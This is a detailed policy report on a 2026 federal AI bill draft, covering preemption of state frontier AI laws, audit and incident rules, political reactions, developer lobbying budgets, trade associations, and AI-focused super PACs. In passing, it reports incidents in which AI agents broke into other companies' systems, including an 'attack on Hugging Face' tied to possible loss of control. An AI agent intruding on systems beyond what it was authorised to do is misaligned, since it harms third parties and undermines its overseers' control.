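Suppose a novelist suspects that a large developer trained a model on pirated copies of her books. Under AB 2013, she can read the developer's summary of its training data, which may give her a general idea of where the text came from. If Congress enacted the draft on March 1, 2027, California could no longer enforce the duty to publish that summary, and the developer could take it down the same day. The novelist could still sue for copyright infringement, but she would have less information about the training data.

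The federal transparency report would not replace the training data summary, because it would not have to describe the training data. It would have to cover a model's release date, languages, intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments, among other things. Trahan's office explained that the draft would concentrate reporting on frontier developers and exempt start-ups and open-source developers. That is a reason to end the duty for small companies but not for OpenAI or Google, which Congress could have kept under the rule with a revenue threshold.

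California might argue that AB 2013 governs what a company tells the public about a product it offers, so it falls under the exception for deployment. If that argument failed, the state could not enforce the law until March 2030, when the ban would expire unless Congress renewed it.

### What developers would owe in return

The draft takes many of its definitions and deadlines from SB 53, including the computing threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers and the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The draft is stricter than any of the three state laws in several respects.

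| Subject | State frontier laws | Federal draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers with little revenue | Lighter duties in California and New York | No duties at $50 million in revenue or less |
| Theft of a model that injures nobody | No report | Report within 15 days |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Independent audit | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Every six months |
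| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | The same, and whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Who sees the audit report | The public and the state, with redactions | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million for each day a violation lasts |
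| Whistleblower protection | Employees in California | Employees and contractors |

The incident rule would have changed what OpenAI had to report that summer. It would have counted unauthorized access to a model's weights, a failure of risk-mitigation measures, or a loss of control as a "critical safety incident," even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted, although the draft does not define "loss of control." A company that hid such an incident for 90 days past the reporting deadline could have faced penalties of up to $90 million.

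Private firms, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, would conduct the audits. To get the required license from CAISI, a firm would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its planned methods. It would then examine whether a developer had kept its promises and whether the developer's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

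That standard is a cost-benefit test. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model expected to speed up cancer research could therefore pass with a higher risk than one that writes advertisements. In Illinois, TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is much stronger against this standard, because an auditor would have to estimate the value of a new technology as well as its dangers.

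Suppose an auditor decides that a developer's tests for biological weapons risk are too weak. An Illinois auditor could check only whether the developer had run the tests it promised. The federal auditor would report the weakness to CAISI and recommend a remedy. Within 30 days after the audit, the developer would have to tell CAISI how it planned to respond and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. Within another 14 days, it would have to tell the auditor what it had done.

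A company could respond to an auditor's recommendation by saying that it had done nothing. The draft sets penalties for failing to hire an auditor, withholding access, or filing a misleading report, but none for rejecting a recommendation. The audit rules also would not let an auditor stop a release. CAISI could write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, so the audit's effect would depend largely on the administration in office.

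The draft limits auditors' liability but contains no safe harbor for developers. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse to audit frontier models, because a single lawsuit could ruin them. But an auditor that isn't liable for carelessness has less reason to be careful, and the main remaining check is CAISI's power to revoke its license.

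State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules if they opted in, which Trahan's office presents as a safeguard against a federal government that does nothing. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued first, a state could not sue the same company over the same violation while that case was pending. If the state sued first, a federal suit would put its case on hold, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might leave the state with nothing to pursue.

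One clause may also contain a drafting mistake. If a company gives CAISI information, the clause bars any government from using it "to regulate an activity of such entity". Read literally, this could stop an attorney general from using an audit report to seek a penalty, although other parts of the draft send the reports to attorneys general for that purpose.

The timing favors developers. Preemption would begin on the day of enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. If the bill were enacted on March 1, 2027, California's frontier law would lapse immediately, and the federal framework duty might not apply until March 1, 2028. During that year, no frontier law would require a developer to keep the promises in its safety framework. The federal duties would then last only two years,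 because they expire when preemption does.

### Who objected, and how well the text supports them

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission as saying the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the task. This opposition mattered more than most because Obernolte had sought a Democratic partner to make preemption bipartisan.

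Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would replace the minimum standards set by state laws with a federal maximum. That week, before the draft was public, his group had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

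Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project also called the draft a federal ceiling, and said it would give up present and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The second claim goes too far, because the draft preserves general civil rights and consumer laws, lets states regulate chatbots once people are using them, and imposes audits that only Illinois has come close to requiring. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as "largely preserving state authority over AI deployment and consumer applications".

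Haworth's case is stronger for future laws. Some protections for children work only if they apply before a product exists. For example, a state law requiring developers to search their training data for sexual images of children would regulate development, so the draft would probably block it, even though the state could still punish anyone who possessed the images.

Two union presidents, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, answered with a joint "hard no", the Washington Examiner reported. They called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The draft would not preempt state laws on how employers use AI, the laws most likely to affect their members, but it offers workers little in exchange. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, employers would have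 to disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, and the Labor Department would collect more data and study ways to help displaced workers.

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that anyone would enforce the new duties. Without federal staff to pursue violations, he said, the measures would be "just words on paper". The sponsors had tried to address this by authorizing $100 million a year for CAISI, which Trahan's office says now receives $15 million. Authorization doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still have to appropriate the full amount each year. CAISI would also need to hire enough experts to license auditors before the first audits were due.

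Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, supported the audits and welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk. He still opposed preemption, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft only partly meets that test. It protects more than the state laws do on audits, incident reports and penalties, but less on training data and public access to audit reports. It would also leave developers without a binding safety framework for up to a year.

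Opponents of regulation disliked the draft too. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

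### How the draft compares with what companies wanted

The developers had told the federal government what they wanted well before June 2026, mostly in their March 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. Some, especially OpenAI, had changed their positions since then. The table combines those federal requests with the companies' positions on state bills, which give some idea of what they might accept nationally. A dash means that no request on the subject appears in the company's submission or press accounts of it.

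| | Preemption | Testing before release | Audits | Liability | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | In 2025, state rules on frontier model security; in 2026, matching state laws that Congress could codify | In 2025, voluntary federal testing; in 2026, technical assessments under federal rules | Backed the Illinois audit in 2026 | Asked for protection in 2025; disowned the Illinois shield in 2026 | Would test models, share intelligence and develop auditing standards |
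| Anthropic | Acceptable in exchange for a binding federal transparency standard | Federal tests for national security risks; developers publish their own testing | Backed audits in Illinois and outside evaluators in Massachusetts | Opposed the Illinois shield | – |
| Google | State laws that affect frontier models | – | Opposed the Massachusetts evaluators | Developers not responsible for misuse by customers or users | – |
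| Meta | Complained of fragmented state rules; reportedly lobbied to block them | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – |
| June 2026 draft | All state laws on developing AI models, for three years | No approval needed; federal testing stays voluntary | Required every six months | No shield for developers; auditors mostly immune | Licenses auditors, receives reports and evaluates models |

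The draft's preemption is broader than OpenAI or Google asked for in 2025, when both limited their requests to frontier models. Neither company would get what it wanted on liability. OpenAI would get the strong federal office it wanted, but the audits would be mandatory, whereas participation in its 2025 plan was voluntary.

Anthropic's 2025 position comes closest to the draft's basic bargain, in which states give up their laws and developers accept a binding federal standard. That doesn't show that Anthropic shaped the text. The sponsors could have taken most of the transparency rules straight from California's law, and the audits go well beyond anything in Dario Amodei's federal proposal. If Trahan's account is right, Anthropic affected the negotiations less directly, when its announcement of what Mythos could do gave a Democrat a reason to accept preemption after months of requests from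 Obernolte had failed.

xAI is harder to place. The draft would override the training-data law that the company had failed to block in court. Trahan's office justified this with the burden on small developers, and nothing in its explanation connects the decision to xAI.

### The White House prefers voluntary testing

In March 2026 the White House released a framework for federal legislation, as Trump's December order had instructed. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* presented the Obernolte-Trahan draft as a response to that call for legislation. But the administration wanted a less strict law than the two representatives had written. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

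The White House had also held talks on a different trade, in which Congress would preempt state AI laws and pass a child safety law in return. This trade would address the concern that turned Marsha Blackburn and other Republicans against the moratorium in 2025. It would do less for Democrats worried about catastrophic risk, because a law on children's use of chatbots would not require anyone to test whether a model could help make biological weapons. States that already protect children would gain only if the federal law were stronger than their own or left their laws in place.

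In May, the White House shelved an order on reviewing AI models before release. A few days before the House draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Roll Call described these as cyber reviews, a narrower subject than the catastrophic risks the House draft covers.

Voluntary reviews can be useful because federal agencies have classified intelligence about hackers and weapons that no private auditor could obtain, and a developer that wants government customers has good reason to cooperate. But a company can decline a voluntary review, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to do so. The order also gave developers no relief from state laws. In 2025, OpenAI had proposed to take part in voluntary testing in exchange for preemption, but the administration was now offering only the testing.

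The House draft would not have made government testing compulsory either. CAISI would evaluate models, but it would rely on public information, audit reports and whatever companies chose to provide. Outside auditors would have a right of access, but they would visit twice a year, so a developer could release a model between visits. CAISI could order an extra audit after a major change to a model. So none of the federal proposals that reached this stage would have required an independent check before each release.

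### The bargain after the midterms

Pressure on Congress grew over the summer as developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026) reported a broader willingness to regulate AI development but warned that doing so might take time (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

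The June draft would end existing state laws on development. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan also sponsored, has somewhat narrower preemption. It bans "new substantive obligations," which suggests that states could keep at least some of their existing laws, though courts would have to decide whether an amendment to an old law counts as a new obligation. In November, Trahan went further and called for a federal floor.

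Congress had still not passed a preemption statute by the end of that month. Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. To add preemption to another bill in the closing weeks of the session, supporters would again need 60 votes in the Senate, an obstacle the Center for American Progress had pointed out in 2025.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Several senior Democrats had said a year earlier they would make a national AI standard a first-year priority if they won the House, according to Courier Newsroom, a left-leaning outlet. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* suggested in April that such a standard might cover civil rights testing, transparency and limits on government use of AI, and that Democrats would resist eliminating state rules. It also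 expected industry opposition and divisions within the party to limit what they could pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more hopeful about a federal standard but does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

While Republicans ran Congress, they could put preemption on the agenda and look for a few Democrats to help pass it. From January, the leaders of the new Democratic majority can decline to bring such a bill to a vote. That would leave California's law in force, New York's would take effect on January 1, and Illinois would begin its audits a year later. A failed negotiation is tolerable for a Democrat who likes those laws, so a company that wants relief from them will have to offer more than it did in 2025.

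Democrats cannot write the law alone, however. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Trump might well veto a federal floor, because it would let states keep adding stricter rules, and he has demanded "one Federal Standard" since November 2025.

A compromise would probably resemble the June draft, with strong federal duties in exchange for limited, temporary preemption. Democrats could ask to close the gap between the end of state laws and the start of federal ones, keep the training-data law for large developers, and require companies to act on an auditor's findings. The administration would have to accept mandatory audits, which go well beyond the voluntary reviews it chose in June. The expiry date might make the compromise easier for Democrats to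 accept. Three-year preemption enacted in 2027 would end in 2030, after Trump has left office, so a different president would help decide whether to renew it.

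## Lobbying budgets and trade associations

Anthropic spent less on federal lobbying in all of 2024, when California debated SB 1047, than in an average five weeks in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's lobbying budget has also grown quickly. Lobbying spending is the easiest part of company influence to measure, but it does not show which side a company took. Much of the industry's opposition to frontier AI bills came from trade associations.

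### Federal spending since 2023

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and $2.99 million in 2025. The quarterly figures come from Ithildin, an anonymous research site, and agree with the three-year total of $5.01 million published by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Anthropic started later, but its spending grew faster, from $720,000 in 2024 to $3.13 million in 2025, according to its own reports, which LegiList republishes.

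The table compares these two with the larger companies. Bloomberg compiled the larger companies' 2025 totals, which the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta's 2026 figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The other 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, as summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

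| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter alone |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $2.22 million |

Meta spent more than four times as much on lobbying in 2025 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in early 2026 as in previous years, so the growth in AI lobbying did not come from them. None of these sources gives a total for xAI, whose lawsuits are a better record of what it wanted from the states.

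Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other big technology company in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Reports differ on how much Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent together that quarter. The Albanian news site 24 Orë put the total at nearly $6 million (*Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, put it at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter.

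POGO's numbers imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the individual totals in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* add up to $4.42 million. POGO probably also counted what outside lobbying firms reported earning from these clients. Ithildin does this for OpenAI and gets $6.95 million for 2023 to 2025, instead of $5.01 million. A company that reports its own expenses is supposed to include its payments to outside firms, so the larger figures probably count some money twice, and the lower ones are safer for comparing companies.

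### What the totals leave out

Meta's $26 million paid for lobbying on many subjects besides AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists AI, content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety among the subjects on which Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple lobby. No disclosure shows how much of Meta's total went to lobbying on frontier AI laws.

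The same problem affects Anthropic, even though AI is its whole business. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 20, names seven lobbyists and lists more than a dozen bills and budget measures on chip exports, military AI, children's online safety, jobs and infrastructure. It also covers energy, health care and defense procurement. The Great American AI Act draft came out during the quarter the report covers, but the report does not name it. Lobbying on the draft could fall under AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", one of nine general entries.

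Spending totals also don't show whether a company lobbied for or against a policy, so a combined figure for AI lobbying can include money spent on opposing sides. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $920,000 in the second, when Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic had lobbied on the budget bill's AI provisions, which its chief executive publicly opposed. OpenAI, which had asked the White House for relief from state rules in March, spent $620,000 in the second quarter, and its nonprofit arm separately reported $150,000.

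Anthropic supported laws in California and Illinois and wanted outside evaluators in Massachusetts. This record does not fit the claim Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, made to POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, Anthropic's lobbying on export controls or energy may have had little to do with safety rules.

The federal lobbying form lets an organization use either the disclosure act's definition of lobbying or one from the tax code, so the definition can differ between companies. The tax definitions include some state lobbying and appeals to the public that the act excludes. Otherwise, the totals mostly exclude advertising and research grants, so they leave out the digital advertisements against New York's RAISE Act and the poll Anthropic sponsored in Massachusetts.

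Research funding may matter more than lobbying budgets or trade associations, because legislators rely on experts to tell them which risks are real. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies use this funding to influence the evidence behind policy, and that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. It also objects that some people who wrote a prominent proposal for evidence-based AI policy had conflicts of interest that readers could not easily see. Funding does not prove that a company bought a researcher's conclusions, but readers who know about it can check the work more carefully.

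Counting lobbyists instead of dollars avoids some of these problems but creates others. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The count includes anyone who lobbied on AI even once. Truthout reported that defense contractors were increasingly adding the AI label to lobbying they already did on weapons programs and budgets, so part of the increase is existing work under a new label. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure is a better guide to how many industries now care about AI policy than to what frontier developers wanted from it.

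### State filings

The three states with frontier AI laws collect different lobbying information, so nobody can simply add up what a developer spent on those laws. In California, companies report one total for all the bills they list, so their filings show that a company lobbied on SB 53 but not how much it spent on that bill.

New York's reports also identify bills, which helps explain how Bloomberg Government could tell that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated on measures like the RAISE Act. The clearest dollar figure for the RAISE Act fight covers the American Innovators Network rather than any developer. Illinois asks lobbyists to report what they spend on officials, such as on meals and gifts, but not what their clients pay them. Its register therefore could not show what OpenAI spent supporting SB 3444, or what it or Anthropic spent on SB 315.

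California's lobbying reports don't include election spending, which is recorded separately and is much larger. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reported that technology interests had put tens of millions of dollars into state races that could affect AI regulation and data centers. OpenAI entered the state's campaign records in January by filing a *Statement of Members* (2026), a form for limited liability companies that fund or sponsor political committees.

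### How trade associations work for developers

A trade association collects dues from its members, and its staff take positions after consulting them. Associations appeal to frontier developers partly because they can make arguments a company would rather not make under its own name. They also represent smaller firms, and a warning that audits will hurt start-ups is more persuasive from a group with start-ups among its members than from Google.

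Differences in members' interests make trade associations more likely to oppose bills regulating frontier AI. A shopping site or a cloud company gains nothing from a rule on catastrophic risk and may worry that the next version will cover it. A developer that could accept the rule has little reason to risk losing goodwill by arguing with other members, especially if it would also be happy to see the bill fail.

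Four associations opposed several of the bills. A dash in the table means only that the accounts of that bill record no position.

| Association | Developers identified as members | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechNet | "Many leading AI developers", by its own description | Opposed unless amended | – | Opposed the audit |
| Chamber of Progress | Google | Opposed, then asked for a veto | Asked for a veto | Opposed |
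| NetChoice | Google, Meta | – | Asked for a veto | Opposed, then asked for a veto |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Google, Meta | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto | – | Opposed |

The entries for NetChoice and CCIA rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state social media laws, in which the Supreme Court described both groups as associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube. Membership can change, so the case is firm evidence of who belonged in 2024 but weaker evidence of who belonged when the later bills were considered.

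Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" after Governor Newsom signed it. If Meta was still a member of CCIA in the fall of 2025, it belonged to an association that had urged him to veto the bill, and it did not have to oppose the bill in its own name. Membership would not prove that Meta wanted the veto, and the federal rule on naming active members does not cover a letter to a governor.

A company can make its own position clear, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they testified for Illinois's SB 315 despite TechNet's objection to the audit. Dougherty describes TechNet as a coalition of tech executives from across the industry. A developer that paid dues to TechNet and also lobbied for the bill would have helped fund both sides, but legislators would at least have heard its own position. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not make their positions clear to legislators.

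Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The aims listed in its founding announcement include safety research, best practices, and sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and others, but not lobbying for or against bills. The forum does not appear among the supporters or opponents of the state laws covered here.

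A forum made up of the largest AI developers may affect what laws such as California's SB 53 require in practice, without anyone having to register as a lobbyist. SB 53 tells large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, and such a forum is an obvious place for that consensus to form. If its members agree on a weak method for testing biological risks, a company can cite that method in its framework and comply with the law. If they agree on a strong one, a developer that ignores it will have a harder time defending its framework.

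### The trip to Austin

In late May 2026, the ITI Institute paid for about a dozen congressional aides to fly to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with technology companies. The institute's parent, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), is a trade association that lobbies for federal preemption of state AI laws. House travel rules generally let an organization that employs lobbyists pay only for one-day trips, which may be why the sponsor was a separate nonprofit.

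*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the congressional aides on the trip worked for people with a lot of control over AI legislation. They included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two Democrats who co-chaired their party's AI task force. The hosts included executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released the draft of the Great American AI Act.

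Lobbying totals show little about an event like the three-day trip to Austin for aides. Google's quarterly lobbying expenses might include a lobbyist's working hours there, but the total would not show who spent time with whom. Aides do much of the detailed work on a bill, and few of the groups that opposed preemption could have offered them the same trip.

The trip cannot explain the draft, though. The text was 269 pages long and Obernolte had been negotiating for months, so most of it must have been written before anyone went to Austin. Shaw does not report that an aide to either sponsor was on the trip. The draft also met only some of the industry's goals. According to Shaw, ITI and its members wanted preemption, limits on developers' liability, and voluntary safety standards. The draft included preemption, but it also required audits every six months and had no liability shield for developers.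 ITI still praised it and said it looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation". The House Democrats' AI commission, apparently the task force that Lieu and Foushee helped lead, rejected the draft within hours.

This kind of access may have more effect on later choices, such as which amendments an aide takes seriously or whom the aide calls with a technical question. Senior executives get it without paying for a trip. The Revolving Door Project, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was at the White House in March 2025 discussing a memo of the company's priorities, including preemption. OpenAI disclosed $560,000 in lobbying spending for that quarter, but that total includes no information about the meeting.

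### Research on whether it works

Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences American AI policy, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The study counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence:

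| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as through research funding | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status and prestige of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Lobbying budgets measure only part of the second channel. The experts' answers suggest where to look, but 17 interviews cannot show how often companies use a channel or whether it changes a law. Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, but people who study or work in AI policy may have read the same articles about industry influence, which would make their agreement less informative than it seems. The study also predates every frontier law discussed here.

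A much larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined public comments from companies and others on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664 comments. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the model's work against about 100 hand-annotated comments, and sorted the sources into research, legal citations, government documents and websites.

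The study tested for "information capture", in which an industry gains control of a decision by supplying more technical material than regulators or rivals can match. The comments showed little sign of this. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Commenters in every group commonly cited their own work, but a small number of organizations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

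This is good evidence that AI companies do not overwhelm regulators through public comments alone. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers in particular, because the business category includes every kind of company and the study counts trade associations separately. The study also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its most technical material. A company that expects to persuade officials in a meeting also has no need to fill its public comment with citations. Most importantly, the study measured what went into the process but did not test whether any of it changed a rule.

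Studies of how comments affect other federal rules have had mixed results. Tran and colleagues review work by Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, as well as computational studies that found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what agencies adopted. Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it had made no related change to the binding text. In Love's view, agencies acknowledge comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, partly to protect a rule in court.

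Those studies concern agencies, which have to consider public comments and usually explain their decisions. Legislators have no such duty, and Newsom's veto message does not respond to the companies' letters one by one. There are also only a handful of frontier bills, each with different sponsors, opponents and timing, so a statistical comparison of heavily and lightly lobbied bills would have little data. Comparing dated drafts of a single bill, as with SB 1047, gives better evidence.

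## Rival super PACs in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 elections, super PACs focused on AI spent more than $70 million on candidates for Congress, most of it through two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors are the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. Public First, which has close ties to Anthropic, wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws until Congress passes stronger protections. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans.

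### Who funds the two networks

The networks have much the same structure, with a super PAC for each party and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launched | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic one | Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican |
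| Main super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit, not for use in elections |
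| Announced fundraising | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |

Leading the Future has announced much larger totals than its federal filings show. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings. The group raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported, and nothing in the second. An announced total can include gifts to a nonprofit and pledges that donors have not yet paid. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, which may explain part of the gap.

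Despite their rivalry, the networks partly agree on regulation. CNBC found that both favor some safeguards, including protections for children online. Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposed state laws as such, and Carson said that if Congress took a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". The networks mainly disagree about how much Congress must do before it overrides state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic were divided over the same question in 2025.

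Several smaller groups joined in. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, with money from union members, safety researchers and a former Andreessen Horowitz partner. By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). On the other side, The Next Web (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, whose reported donors included Elon Musk, had pledged about $100 million.

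Anthropic also registered an employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, on April 3, and each employee may give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The PAC planned to support candidates from both parties. OpenAI has no employee-funded PAC.

Meta concentrated on state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Meta-funded super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for the state's legislative races. These budgets are large for state races, and state legislatures have written every frontier AI law so far. But neither company answered Jenkins's questions, so it is unclear how much they cared about the candidates'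 views on frontier models.

### The strategy borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future took much of its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted rules its donors disliked, and spent money on allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake quickly claimed credit. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, and CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending.

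A legislator who sees a colleague lose after a super PAC spends millions of dollars on attack advertisements may drop a bill, even if the super PAC never spends anything in that legislator's own district. The same fund can therefore threaten hundreds of politicians at once, as long as they believe its spending decided the race.

The advertisements are usually about subjects other than AI. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas the network promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026) found both advertisements while analyzing more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The Gober advertisement cost about $372,000 to air and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Focusing on other issues makes sense if the aim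 is to elect a grateful candidate, because voters care more about them. But it also means that a victory is almost no evidence of whether voters agree with the donors on AI.

Some of the spending is hard to trace. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed in May against Think Big and American Mission. The complaint alleged that each had paid almost all its money to a single company set up shortly after the super PAC itself, and that this hid the firms doing the work. According to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations by late October.

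### OpenAI's distance from Leading the Future

On June 1, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that Brockman and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also said it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations".

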